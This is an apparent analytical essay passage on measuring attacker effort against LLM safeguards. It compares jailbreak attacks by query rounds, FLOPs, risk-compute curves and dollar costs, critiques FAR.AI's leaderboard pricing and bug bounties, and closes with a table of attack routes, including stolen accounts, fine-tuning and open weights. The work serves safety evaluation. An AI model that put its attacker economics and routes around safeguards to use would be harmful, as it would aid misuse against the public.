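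| Model | Median rounds | Mean rounds | Most rounds for one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1 | 4.46 | 316 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 2 | 16.90 | 926 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5 | 8.03 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 | 17.36 | 87 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 31 | 64.96 | 402 |

One request took 926 rounds, 55% of all the rounds spent on MiMo-7B-RL. Without it, the mean for that model would fall from 16.9 to 7.7 rounds per request. On Mistral-7B, one request took 71% of the rounds, and the other 99 averaged 1.3 each.

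The choice of average can therefore reverse a ranking. By the mean, MiMo-7B-RL is twice as hard to break as Qwen2.5-7B, but by the median, Qwen2.5-7B is almost three times as hard to break as MiMo-7B-RL. A fixed budget hides the hard requests. When Xiu and colleagues capped the attack at 30 rounds, it succeeded on 99% of requests to Mistral-7B, but that figure doesn't show that one request had once taken 316 rounds.

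Which figure to use depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker with a single question, or with several that would serve equally well, will probably need something near the median effort. If her project stalls until she has an answer to every question, she will have to work through the hard ones too, so the mean is a better guide to her total effort. But this mean depends so heavily on one request in a hundred that it could change a lot with a different set of requests.

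A round is also more than one query, since it samples at least 30 answers from the model and then runs up to ten optimisation steps. Xiu and colleagues compared their attack with four others by allowing each 300 optimisation steps per request, a limit that doesn't count the sampling or any other work around the steps. On Llama-3-8B, the five attacks took between 1.7 and 23.2 hours to get through the same requests.

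### What a flagged query costs

Nobody tried to stop any of these tests. On a live service, a safeguard can flag a request as suspicious, and enough flags can end an account. A flagged query therefore sets the attacker back more than an unflagged one, even though both add one to the query count.

Suppose a developer closes an account after 20 flags. An attacker who sends 50 queries and triggers a flag with every one will use up two accounts and start on a third. Another who sends 5,000 queries and triggers ten flags will keep her account. The first attack takes a hundredth as many queries but may be harder to sustain. In general, if a share f of Q queries raises flags and the developer closes accounts after b flags, the attack uses up about Qf/b accounts.

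*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated attack from the AI Security Institute beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which had survived thousands of hours of human red-teaming. The attack took 660,000 queries and cost $330, and it raised many flags. Breaking the classifier that screens prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5 took more queries (800,000) but less money ($210), so which classifier was harder to break depends on the measure used.

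Davies and colleagues don't give a total for the flags, which they describe only as "a large number". The total matters because they worked from accounts that were exempt from bans, and they say repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account closed. If one query in ten raised a flag and the developer closed accounts after 50 flags, 660,000 queries would use up 1,320 accounts. Setting up that many without being noticed might be more work than running the attack.

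The totals also leave out months of research and development, so they cover only the use of a finished tool. They are most useful for comparing targets under the same attack. The attack needed only 25,000 to 30,000 queries against a simple classifier that the team made by prompting a small model. Anthropic's classifiers took more than 20 times as many, a meaningful difference even if neither figure measures the total effort a criminal would need.

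Testers could report flags as well as queries, and developers can do this best because they keep the records. An outside tester may see only that the model refused, without knowing whether a classifier was triggered or whether anyone will follow up.

### From queries to tokens

Counting tokens instead of queries accounts for differences in query length. A query may contain one line or a hundred pages, and a longer query takes more computation and usually costs more. A single total can also include the tokens used by the attacker model, the target and the judge.

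But using tokens as a unit requires a rule for counting them. A model normally processes the whole conversation again before each new answer. If each of ten turns adds 300 tokens, the conversation contains 3,000 tokens, but the model has processed 300 + 600 + … + 3,000 = 16,500. Developers can store and reuse some of the earlier work, so the actual computation may lie in between. Models also split text into tokens differently, so the same prompt can have a different number of tokens on each.

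A token count doesn't show how many separate attempts an attacker made. A total of 100,000 tokens could be one very long prompt or a thousand short ones. The thousand prompts give the attacker many more chances to succeed, but they also give the safeguards many more chances to flag the activity.

A token also takes more computation on a large model than on a small one. If an attacker model with half a billion parameters and a target model with eight billion each process 1,000 tokens, the target does 16 times as much computation. Adding their token counts together gives both models' tokens equal weight.

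### From tokens to FLOPs

Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs) removes that difference. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) had already used total FLOPs as an attacker's budget in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They objected that attack papers report different combinations of query counts, running times, prompt lengths and measures of how natural the prompts look, so nobody can compare the attacks fairly.

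Ehghaghi and colleagues build a whole evaluation on this unit. They start from a standard approximation for a forward pass, in which a model processes text once:

FLOPs ≈ 2NL

N is the number of parameters in the model and L is the number of tokens. The factor of 2 comes from roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. A backward pass, which calculates gradients, takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

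One step of each attack then costs the following, where M stands for the target, J for the judge and A for the attacker model:

- Template attack: 2N_M L_gen + 2N_J L_J
- Model-refined attack: the same, plus 2N_A L_A
- Gradient attack: the template cost, plus (128 + 3) × 2N_M L_opt

L_gen is the length of the target's answer, L_J the length of what the judge reads, and L_A the length of what the attacker model reads and writes. L_opt is the length of the prompt the gradient attack adjusts. The 128 accounts for the candidate changes, and the 3 for a backward pass plus an allowance for extra work.

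Ehghaghi and colleagues give average lengths of 180 to 320 tokens for the target's answers, 1,800 to 2,200 for the judge's input and 80 to 120 for the prompt being adjusted. A target with 8 billion parameters uses 2 × 8 billion × 250 operations, or 4 trillion (4 TFLOPs), to write 250 tokens. The judge, which also has 8 billion parameters, uses 32 TFLOPs to read 2,000 tokens. The table shows the computation for a full step at these lengths, with 100 tokens for the gradient attack's prompt and an assumed 500 tokens for the attacker model, which has 7 billion parameters.

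| Attack | Target's answer | Judge | Search for a better prompt | Total TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 4 | 32 | 0 | 36 |
| Model-refined | 4 | 32 | 7 | 43 |
| Gradient | 4 | 32 | 210 | 246 |

The best reason to convert queries into computation is that a gradient step takes almost seven times as much computation as a template step, although both count as one query. But the judge accounts for 89% of the template attack's computation, and its verdict only determines when the attack stops, not what the next prompt will be. An attacker who read the answers herself would need 4 TFLOPs per step instead of 36, so most of the measured effort comes from the testers' choice of judge.

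The formula also leaves out the computing power the target uses to read the prompt, because L_gen covers only the answer. This matters little when prompts are short, but the same target would use about 160 TFLOPs to read a 10,000-token attack prompt.

### The risk-compute curve

Ehghaghi and colleagues turn the compute used per step into a measure of robustness by varying the number of steps an attack may take, up to ten. For each limit, they record the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded, which they call the risk, and the average FLOPs used per request. Plotting risk against FLOPs gives the risk-compute curve. The compute to 50% risk is the average FLOPs used per request at the first limit where the attack succeeds on at least half of the requests.

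In a hypothetical example, an attack uses 36 TFLOPs per step on each of four requests. It succeeds on the first request at step one, on the second at step two and on the third at step five, and never succeeds on the fourth. With a limit of one step, the risk is 25% and the average compute is 36 TFLOPs per request. With a limit of two, the attack uses one step on the first request and two on each of the others. That is seven steps in total, or an average of 63 TFLOPs per request. The risk is now 50%, so the compute to 50% risk is 63 TFLOPs.

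That figure is the compute used per request, including failed requests. The attacker has used 252 TFLOPs to get two jailbreaks, or 126 TFLOPs per jailbreak. Compute per request and compute per jailbreak are easy to confuse, and at 50% risk they can differ by a factor of two.

### Totals that are too small

The published compute totals don't fit the stated token lengths. Every request needs at least one call to the judge, which takes 28.8 TFLOPs even at the shortest stated length of 1,800 tokens, so no average should be lower than that. But 10 of the 24 finite totals in the paper's main results table are lower. The smallest is 8.2 TFLOPs, for a template attack on a model with half a billion parameters. The target's answer would use about 0.25 TFLOPs of that, leaving enough for the judge to read about 500 tokens at most.

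According to an appendix, the software cuts the text it sends to the judge to 1,000 characters of prompt and 1,500 characters of answer. This may partly explain the discrepancy, because it would make the judge's input much shorter than 2,000 tokens. Ehghaghi and colleagues don't say whether the stated lengths refer to the text before or after this cut.

The gradient attack's lowest figure for a model with 8 billion parameters is 59.3 TFLOPs. Shorter judge inputs can't explain this, because the search alone should take at least 168 TFLOPs per step on a model of that size. In the procedure the paper describes, the model answers once before the search begins, so requests that succeeded immediately might have used very little computing power. But the printed formula includes the search at every step.

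A second summary figure, "average efficiency", has a similar problem. Ehghaghi and colleagues report it in risk per TFLOP, but they define it as the area under the curve divided by the largest compute budget, which gives an average risk with no unit.

The comparisons still have some value, since the same software presumably produced all the totals. They are safest between models under one attack, because comparisons between attacks depend on the judge. At the stated lengths, a gradient step takes about seven times as much computation as a template step, but the ratio is about 18 if the judge reads only 500 tokens. This dependence weakens the unit's main advantage, which is that others can reproduce it.

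### Larger models cost more to attack

A target's size also affects its score directly. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold under the gradient attack, from 20.0 to 399.7 TFLOPs, but only 2.8-fold under the template attack, from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs. They conclude that size gives strong protection against attacks that need a lot of computation, but little protection against attacks that don't.

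Part of this contrast comes from the formula. Every calculation on the larger model takes about 15 times as much computing power, so the gradient attack's total would rise steeply even if the attack succeeded against both models after the same number of steps. In the template attack, most of the computing power goes to the judge, which stays the same size, so the total grows by a much smaller factor than the amount used by the target.

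The success rates support a weaker version of the conclusion. After ten steps, the gradient attack succeeds on 99% of requests to the small model and 73% to the large one, while the template attack's success rate falls only from 99% to 94%. The larger model resists the gradient attack better, but not 20 times better. A developer could raise the compute needed to reach 50% risk by making a model bigger, without making it more likely to refuse.

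### When safety training reverses the ranking

The clearest reason not to rely on a single FLOP figure comes from comparing Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training through reinforcement learning.

| Attack | TFLOPs to 50% risk, Qwen3-4B | TFLOPs to 50% risk, SafeRL | Success after ten steps, Qwen3-4B | Success after ten steps, SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 21.2 | 24.5 | 86% | 83% |
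| Model-refined | 31.3 | 44.8 | 98% | 75% |
| Gradient | Not reached | 189.0 | 36% | 67% |

The extra training made the model-refined attack require about 43% more effort. But it let the gradient attack pass a 50% success rate, which it never did within ten steps on the original model. Ehghaghi and colleagues found the same reversal on a second set of requests. They attribute it to the training material, which consisted of harmful prompts in natural language and contained nothing like the odd strings of text that a gradient attack produces.

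The "not reached" result depends heavily on the ten-step limit. Xiu and colleagues used a different gradient attack, which broke Qwen3-4B on all 100 of their requests in a median of five rounds of up to ten steps each. With a longer test, Ehghaghi and colleagues might have obtained a finite figure for the original model too, although the safety-trained model could still have taken less effort to break.

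The success rates also show the reversal, but counting FLOPs lets us compare the attacks with each other. An attacker free to choose would use the template attack on either model, since it reaches 50% risk with the least computation. By that standard, SafeRL is about 16% harder to break, and the gradient result matters less than it first appears. But this assumes that the attacker will accept success on half of her requests.

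The ranking can also change within one attack. Under the model-refined attack, the original model holds up better than SafeRL when the attacker has little computing power, but worse when the attacker has more. A compute-to-50% figure doesn't show this change because it uses only one point from each model's curve.

Averages over all kinds of harm can mislead in a similar way. For SafeRL under the template attack, the compute needed to reach 50% risk varies about fivefold between categories, with harassment taking the most compute to elicit and cybercrime the least. On the second set of requests, which uses different categories, the gap is about threefold. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the safety training covered some harms much more thoroughly than others.

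In cybercrime and illegal activities, the attacker gained more risk per TFLOP from SafeRL than from the original model. The paper's text also lists chemical and biological weapons and drugs, but the figure caption lists misinformation instead. Either way, the compute needed to attack a model can rise overall while falling in the category that worries its developer most.

### The case for FLOPs and its limits

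The argument for measuring attacker effort in FLOPs is that they don't depend on hardware, put all the parts of an automated attack on a single scale, and can be converted into money. The first claim is largely right, provided that laboratories count FLOPs by the same rules.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that the models ranked similarly on their two sets of requests, though some requests appear in both. Ranking the models by compute to 50% risk gave a Spearman correlation between the sets of at least 0.98 for each attack. Ranking by success rate gave at least 0.96, so using FLOPs made the rankings only slightly more stable.

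Neither set of results includes a leading commercial model, and the largest target had about 8 billion parameters. Developers of closed models generally don't publish the parameter count, N, so an outsider can't apply the formula. If guesses at a model's size range from 200 billion to 2 trillion parameters, the FLOP estimate also varies by a factor of ten. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, so knowing the full size would not be enough to calculate the FLOP figure. There are query and dollar totals for the attack by Davies and colleagues, but nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI could plot it on a risk-compute curve.

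The developers could do the calculation themselves, but they would have to be careful about publishing it. Anyone who knew both the FLOPs and the number of tokens could divide the FLOPs by the tokens to estimate the model's size.

FLOPs also leave out human thought, so the months of research by Davies and colleagues would add nothing to the total. Nor do they include earlier work on a prompt. The template attack takes little effort partly because somebody else wrote the templates, and whoever tests a finished prompt measures only the effort of using it. An attacker can also do most of the computation on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised prompts on a model with half a billion parameters, then tried them on one with 8 billion. The prompts worked on only 15% of requests, but the search used a small fraction of the computation it would have needed on the larger model. The FLOPs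 in such an attack depend mainly on the small model, and may be a poor measure of how well the target's safeguards work.

Researchers also disagree about whether a defence is secure because attacking it takes a lot of computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues think defenders should aim to make attacks take too much computation to be worthwhile, and shouldn't expect perfect robustness. Boreiko and colleagues worry that a defence may look strong only because the attacks against it take a lot of computation, so they preferred to test with a filter that needs little computation and that researchers could therefore attack thoroughly. Both positions make sense if the computation measured is for the least demanding attack that works. But Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only three attacks, none of them adapted to a particular defence, so a real attacker may have one that needs less computation.

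The attacks also took little computing power. On a single graphics card, attacking one model with 200 requests and up to ten steps took between half an hour and an hour for the template and model-refined attacks, and 3 to 10 hours for the gradient attack, or at most three minutes per request. A ninefold difference in FLOPs between two attacks matters little to an attacker who has the computing power to run both.

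Converting FLOPs into money is less straightforward than Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest. They say that rankings by FLOPs carry over to rankings by cost, up to a factor that depends on the hardware or the contract. This works if one factor applies to the whole attack, but an attacker may run her own model at home and pay a developer for access to the target model, and these two parts may have different factors.

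Suppose one attack uses 100 TFLOPs on the attacker's own machine and 10 on the target, while another uses 20 and 40. The second uses less computation in total, 60 TFLOPs compared with 110. But if each operation on the target costs the attacker ten times as much as one on her own machine, the first attack is cheaper, costing as much as 200 TFLOPs on her machine compared with 420 for the second.

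## Dollars

Testers can add up the different kinds of effort in an attack by putting a dollar price on each. Suppose an attacker spends 20 hours reading forums and checking answers, buys three accounts at $20 each and runs 5,000 automated prompts at two cents each. If her time is worth $40 an hour, the attack costs $800 in labour, $60 in accounts and $100 in prompts, or $960 in all. Anyone can compare that total with a criminal group's budget.

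Most of the total depends on the assumed wage. The total would be $360 at $10 an hour and $3,160 at $150 an hour. A hobbyist who jailbreaks models for fun may put no price on her time.

### Cost to break

Security economists proposed a dollar measure of attacker effort long before chatbot jailbreaks existed. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) argued that developers had little reason to invest in security because customers couldn't tell secure software from insecure software. He wanted to rate products by their "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a weakness.

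This definition removes differences in skill, because only the cheapest attacker counts. But a tester then has to find that attacker, and Schechter proposed doing so by offering money. If a company pays $5,000 for a working attack on a rival's product, that product's cost to break is at most $5,000, since a criminal could have bought the attack for the same price. To show that its own product is stronger, the company offers a reward for each weakness reported and repairs it. Once the reports stop, the company can claim that its product's cost to break is at least the reward. To avoid overpaying, it can start with a small reward and raise it over time.

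Schechter gave the example of a system that costs $1,000 to break and protects $100. He noted in a footnote that treating it as safe assumes the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. The blog Chosen Plaintext (2015) makes a similar objection to the dollar figures that cryptographers quote. In its example, an attack costs $1 million for one target and $1.01 million for two. Adding the second target costs only $10,000, so a second target worth $100,000 is still worth attacking, even though the average cost is $505,000 per target. A dollar figure for finding a jailbreak is likewise the cost of the first break.

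### Search cost, reward and market price

A jailbreak can have three prices. The search cost is what someone spends to find it. The reward is what a developer pays for a report, and the market price is what a buyer would pay for a working copy.

Rewards are the easiest dollar figures to look up. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten of its biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) again offered $25,000 for one prompt, but with five questions instead of ten. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 in July, for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

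The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists a bounty of up to $25,000 from Anthropic for a verified universal jailbreak, while Google's programme for reporting abuse excludes jailbreaks. A later post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, lists Anthropic's maximum as $35,000.

These programmes don't meet Schechter's conditions for a lower bound. OpenAI selects participants from applicants, so the person who could find a jailbreak most cheaply may never take part. Its 2025 and April 2026 terms promised the full sum only to the first finder. Someone who thinks she has a one-in-five chance of winning $25,000 has reason to spend at most $5,000 on the search, so a jailbreak might cost far less than $25,000 to find even if nobody claims the reward. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* also criticises OpenAI for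 requiring a non-disclosure agreement and not revealing which reports it accepts or why, which may keep people away.

The size of a reward also reflects what the developer wants. OpenAI may have doubled its offer because it thought jailbreaks had become harder to find, because it valued them more, or because it hoped to attract better applicants.

The market price is the hardest to establish. Schechter's upper bound assumes that a tester would sell to a criminal for the same sum as to a company, but an honest researcher might refuse the criminal at any price. A buyer would also care how long the jailbreak will work before the developer blocks it. The show notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, compare jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws that attackers can exploit because the maker doesn't yet know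 about them. The comparison suggests jailbreaks may be worth money but doesn't give a price.

### How FAR.AI calculates a search cost

FAR.AI measures the first of these prices, the search cost. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, it imagines an attacker who works through a pool of ready-made jailbreak candidates in random order. She screens each candidate on eight harmful requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. She then runs each survivor on many more requests, and stops at the first one that proves to be universal. Her expected cost is

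cost = c × [K₁ + s(K − K₁)] × (V / W) × (N_ind / N_eff)

The formula multiplies four quantities:

- c is the average price of one attempt, calculated from the tokens used and the developer's API price (the rate for access by software).
- The square brackets give the average number of attempts per candidate. K₁ is the size of the screen, K is the size of the full test, and s is the share of candidates that pass the screen.
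- V / W is the number of candidates the attacker expects to try. V is the size of the pool. W adds up each candidate's chance of passing both tests, so it is roughly the number of working jailbreaks in the pool.
- N_ind / N_eff raises the cost when the working jailbreaks are near-duplicates of each other.

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, and a pool of 1,000 contains the equivalent of 20 working jailbreaks. The attacker screens each candidate on 8 of the 103 test requests and tries the other 95 only on those that pass, for an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate. Trying 1,000 / 20 = 50 candidates then costs $87.50, or about $131 if the correction for near-duplicates is 1.5.

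The 103 comes from a standard calculation of sample size. FAR.AI wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak that really works on only 75% of requests, its threshold for universality. It also wants an 80% chance of accepting one that works on 85%, a margin of 10 points above the threshold. With τ for the threshold and δ for the margin, the required number of requests is

K = [(z_α √(τ(1 − τ)) + z_β √((τ + δ)(1 − τ − δ))) / δ]²

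The two z values are the points on the normal curve that match the chosen error rates, 1.645 for 5% and 0.842 for 80%. The calculation is then

K = [(1.645 × 0.433 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6

which rounds up to 103.

The rest of the formula doesn't quite match this calculation. Keeping false acceptances to 5% would require a jailbreak to succeed on 85 of the 103 requests, but FAR.AI's formula for the chance of passing requires only 78 (75%, rounded up). A jailbreak that works on exactly 75% of requests would pass that test almost half the time. FAR.AI partly offsets this by first lowering the success rates of middling candidates, which reduces that chance to a little over a third.

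A real attacker also probably doesn't need so much proof. FAR.AI declared jailbreaks universal after a final test on 72 requests per domain, but someone with 20 questions could just ask the model and see whether it answers. Part of the price therefore pays for statistical certainty, which matters more to a tester than to a criminal.

### The correction for near-duplicates

FAR.AI measures the similarity of two candidates by the share of their techniques that they have in common, ignoring any technique that every candidate uses. If two candidates use seven techniques between them and share three, their similarity is 3/7. For m equally good jailbreaks that all have similarity ρ to one another, the effective number of distinct ones is

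N_eff = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Ten jailbreaks with a similarity of 0.2 count as about 3.6 distinct ones, so the correction multiplies the cost by 2.8. If all ten were identical, it would multiply the cost by ten.

An attacker who draws candidates at random from a pool where 2% work will try about 50 on average, whether or not the successful ones resemble each other. FAR.AI's argument that a cluster of similar successes is harder to find than many scattered ones therefore doesn't hold for this attacker. The correction makes more sense for the developer, because blocking one technique may stop all its near-duplicates at once. Applying it improves the figure as a measure of how exposed the model is, but makes it a less accurate estimate of what an attacker would pay.

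### Several prices from one experiment

FAR.AI reports prices for the attacker who screens candidates and for a "blind" attacker who runs the full test on every candidate.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, screening | Grok 4.5, blind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
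| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

A simpler measure from the same experiment divides the money spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which gives $24 for Grok in the cyber domain. The price of a cyber jailbreak for Grok is therefore $24, $206 or $954 depending on the measure, a 40-fold range.

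All three figures are valid, but they measure different things. The $24 is the average cost per jailbreak over many jailbreaks, some of them near-duplicates, although an attacker may need only one. The $206 is the estimated cost of finding the first jailbreak and confirming that it works. The $954 is what the same search would cost if the attacker also ran full tests on hopeless candidates.

FAR.AI says that the choice of method changes the costs but not the ranking of the models, and its figures support this. But the ranking of domains does change. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls cyber the weakest domain for Grok because of the $24 figure, but for the screening attacker, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which random search broke Grok. On Gemini, chemical jailbreaks are the cheapest for the screening attacker, while explosives jailbreaks are the cheapest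 for the blind one. A developer who used these prices to decide which domain to fix first would choose differently depending on the method.

FAR.AI's announcement says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain tested. But in the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and the random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology.

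### Changing the settings

FAR.AI tested how much its prices depend on its own choices. It varied one setting at a time and took the median price across the five domains for the screening attacker.

| Requests in the screen | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini's price relative to Grok's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind) | $925 | $3,300 | 3.6 times |
| 1 | $129 | $323 | 2.5 times |
| 3 | $122 | $285 | 2.3 times |
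| 8 (FAR.AI's choice) | $164 | $393 | 2.4 times |
| 30 | $323 | $979 | 3.0 times |

Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini at every setting, and both are cheaper than the other two models, which is good evidence that the order doesn't depend on the size of the screen. The size of the gap between Grok and Gemini does depend on it. By FAR.AI's simpler measure the gap is even wider, and Gemini costs 4.8 times as much to break as Grok ($278 compared with $58). A screen of three requests, smaller than the one FAR.AI's "smart" attacker uses, would cut the price of breaking either model by about a quarter.

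The margin δ has a larger effect on the absolute figures. Narrowing it from 20 points to 5 raises the full test from 21 requests to 441, and FAR.AI reports that costs rise roughly in proportion, though the order of the models stays the same. FAR.AI reasonably describes this as a change in the unit of cost, but readers who see costs in dollars won't expect the unit to depend on a statistical margin.

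A stricter definition of success also makes jailbreaks look cheaper. Under FAR.AI's formula, raising the universality threshold from 60% to 90% cuts the full test from 142 requests to 25, because the expected results vary less at high success rates. FAR.AI found that the overall cost falls even though fewer candidates pass at 90%. An attacker who wants a more reliable jailbreak would therefore appear to need less money, which makes dollar cost a doubtful measure of difficulty.

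### Where the $14,200 comes from

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are both listed at "over $14,200" in every domain. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either, so W is close to zero and the formula gives an almost infinite cost. FAR.AI therefore replaces W with a statistical limit, the rule of three. If nothing in a random sample of 1,000 candidates works, then with 95% confidence fewer than about three in 1,000 would work in general. An attacker would therefore have to try at least 1,000 / 3, or about 334 candidates, on average.

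This floor depends on how many candidates FAR.AI tests. If it had tested 100 and found nothing, the floor would have been about $1,420, and with 10,000, about $142,000. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost for these models "above $14,200 and rising", but that figure will rise only if FAR.AI runs more tests without success.

The floor for a model that was never broken can be lower than the price of a weaker model. If FAR.AI had found one fully reliable jailbreak among its 1,000 candidates, W would be 1 and the attacker would expect to try 1,000 candidates, three times as many as for a model where the search found nothing. At the same cost per candidate, the model that broke once would have a price of about $42,600, while the model that never broke is listed at over $14,200.

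FAR.AI says it is 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. The rule of three supports a weaker claim, because it sets a minimum only for the average cost. If three candidates in 1,000 worked, about 63% of attackers would pay less than the average, and about one in ten would pay less than a tenth of it.

FAR.AI doesn't explain why the floor is the same for all models and for both attackers. By its formula, the blind attacker would make about 34,400 attempts (334 × 103). If almost every candidate failed the screen, the screening attacker would make only about 2,700 (334 × 8), so her floor should be about a thirteenth as high. The floors should also differ between models, because the price of an attempt does.

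The biology entries show how much this matters. The random search found no universal biological jailbreak for Grok or Gemini, so both have the same $14,200 floor as the strongest models. But FAR.AI's average of $58 for each of 63 jailbreaks implies it spent about $3,650 on the random search of Grok. The first stage alone took 40,000 attempts, so each cost about nine cents at most. If biology attempts cost about the same, the formula would give a floor of roughly $3,100 for the blind attacker. The screening attacker's floor would be only a few hundred dollars if few candidates passed the screen.

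FAR.AI may have used one price of about 41 cents per attempt for every model and put nearly every candidate through the full test. That would fit the published figures and FAR.AI's sensitivity results, in which the floors stay between $12,500 and $14,200 however large or strict the screen is. But this is a guess, and until FAR.AI explains the calculation, the safest reading of "over $14,200" is that the search found nothing.

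FAR.AI may also have undercounted successful biological jailbreaks, because its automatic grader missed about a third of the biological answers that human reviewers counted as jailbroken. If the grader missed the same share for every candidate, a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't have been quite that even, because the expert-guided search found ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. FAR.AI thinks that grading errors don't affect its comparison of models. Independent evidence also suggests that both companies protect biology better than other domains. When FAR.AI sent its biological requests without any jailbreak, Grok's API blocked more than 80% of them before the model answered, and Gemini's blocked nearly all.

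The "more than a hundredfold" gap in FAR.AI's announcement comes from dividing the $14,200 floor by the $58 average, although the two figures come from different methods. If both figures use the screening attacker's price, the gap is 139-fold for Grok's cheapest domain and 87-fold for its median. If both use the blind attacker's price, the median gap is 15-fold. Each of these gaps is a minimum because $14,200 is a floor.

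### What the price leaves out

In practice, FAR.AI's figure covers only API charges and leaves out labour, the largest item in the opening example. At $50 an hour, $58 would pay for about 70 minutes of work. FAR.AI had to build its toolkit and assemble the test questions, and its report credits 11 technical contributors. The formula also omits the three automatic graders that score each answer, although an attacker would need some way to score answers too.

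These omissions make the price too low for an attacker who starts from nothing. Still, FAR.AI says the components of some successful jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories that anyone could find in about 15 minutes. An attacker with a few good components might not need to build everything from scratch.

Labour matters more for the strongest models. According to the show notes to Gleave's interview, a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Three weeks of work at 40 hours a week and $100 an hour would cost $12,000, nearly as much as FAR.AI's floor, which does not include this labour.

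The price also leaves out adaptive attacks, which adjust each attempt in response to the target's last answer. FAR.AI excluded them because they would have been too expensive to run across many candidates and requests, and Gleave says they are more powerful but use much more API credit. But an attacker needs only one attack. The automated attack by Davies and colleagues cost only a few hundred dollars in fees per target, not counting the research behind it. Their tests covered earlier systems, but they suggest that an adaptive attack could cost far less in API fees than a random search for ready-made jailbreaks, so $14,200 may not be the minimum an attacker has to spend.

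The formula also omits the cost of banned accounts, though a dollar measure could easily include it. Gleave considers bans a weak defence for now because attackers can buy new accounts from resellers. He points out that Anthropic stopped people in China from opening accounts, yet everyone he knows there has one. He suggests that developers could require a deposit of perhaps $500 for access to their latest models. Suppose an attack takes 2,000 queries at ten cents each, half the queries raise flags, and the developer closes an account after 50 flags. The attacker would pay $200 in API fees and lose 20 accounts. If each account required a deposit, she could also forfeit up to $10,000, which would make the attack up to 51 times as expensive without changing the model's answers.

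### When the developer changes its prices

FAR.AI multiplies everything by the price per attempt, so a developer that halves its API prices also halves the measured cost of jailbreaking its model. The lower figure is a correct estimate of what an attacker would pay, but the safeguards are no weaker. A developer could also improve its score by raising prices.

This already affects comparisons between models. FAR.AI's random search cost 4.8 times as much per jailbreak on Gemini as on Grok. Attacks succeeded less often on Gemini, which accounts for a factor of 3.5. The remaining factor of about 1.4 comes from the cost of running the search, which was about $5,000 on Gemini and $3,650 on Grok. That difference largely reflects API prices and the length of answers, and has little to do with how well Gemini resists attack.

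The design of a safeguard can also change the price per attempt. If a filter blocks a request before the model starts writing, the attacker may pay for few or no output tokens. If the model reasons at length before it refuses, the attacker may pay for all of that reasoning. An early filter could therefore make each failed attempt cheaper, even if it stops just as many attacks. Claude Fable 5's API blocked all of FAR.AI's requests that had no jailbreak before the model started writing.

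Testers could avoid much of this by holding prices fixed, as economists do when they adjust for inflation. They could calculate the cost of every new test at, say, July 2026 prices and publish the number of attempts and tokens alongside it. This would make comparisons over time more reliable, but the figure would no longer show what an attack costs today.

FAR.AI says that its dollar figures assume an attacker with its tooling, and that for anyone else they are a relative measure of how hard the models are to jailbreak. This is a reasonable defence of its ranking, in which Grok is the easiest to break, followed by Gemini, then Claude and GPT. But the ranking also depends on the tooling. FAR.AI built most of its attacks from publicly known techniques, so a developer that has worked hard to block those will score well. An attacker with private techniques might find the models closer in difficulty,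 or in a different order.

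## Different attacks, different targets and different definitions of success

Each effort figure applies to one route into a model, one kind of harm and one definition of success. FAR.AI's prices, for example, are for sending ready-made prompts through the API, in one domain at a time, until one works on three quarters of the requests. Changing any of these conditions changes the figure, sometimes more than tenfold.

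### Routes and what limits them

An attacker can get harmful help from a model in several ways, and each way uses up something different.

| Route | What the attacker does | What she is likely to run short of |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or API access | Sends prompts until one works | Queries, and ideas for new prompts |
| Long conversation | Adapts to the model's answers over many turns | Time |
| Splitting the task | Asks for innocent-looking parts and combines the answers | Knowledge of the subject |
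| Multiple or stolen accounts | Replaces each account the developer closes | Accounts |
| Fine-tuning access | Retrains the model to undo its refusals | Training data, and the developer's permission |
| Open weights | Downloads the model and alters it directly | Hardware |

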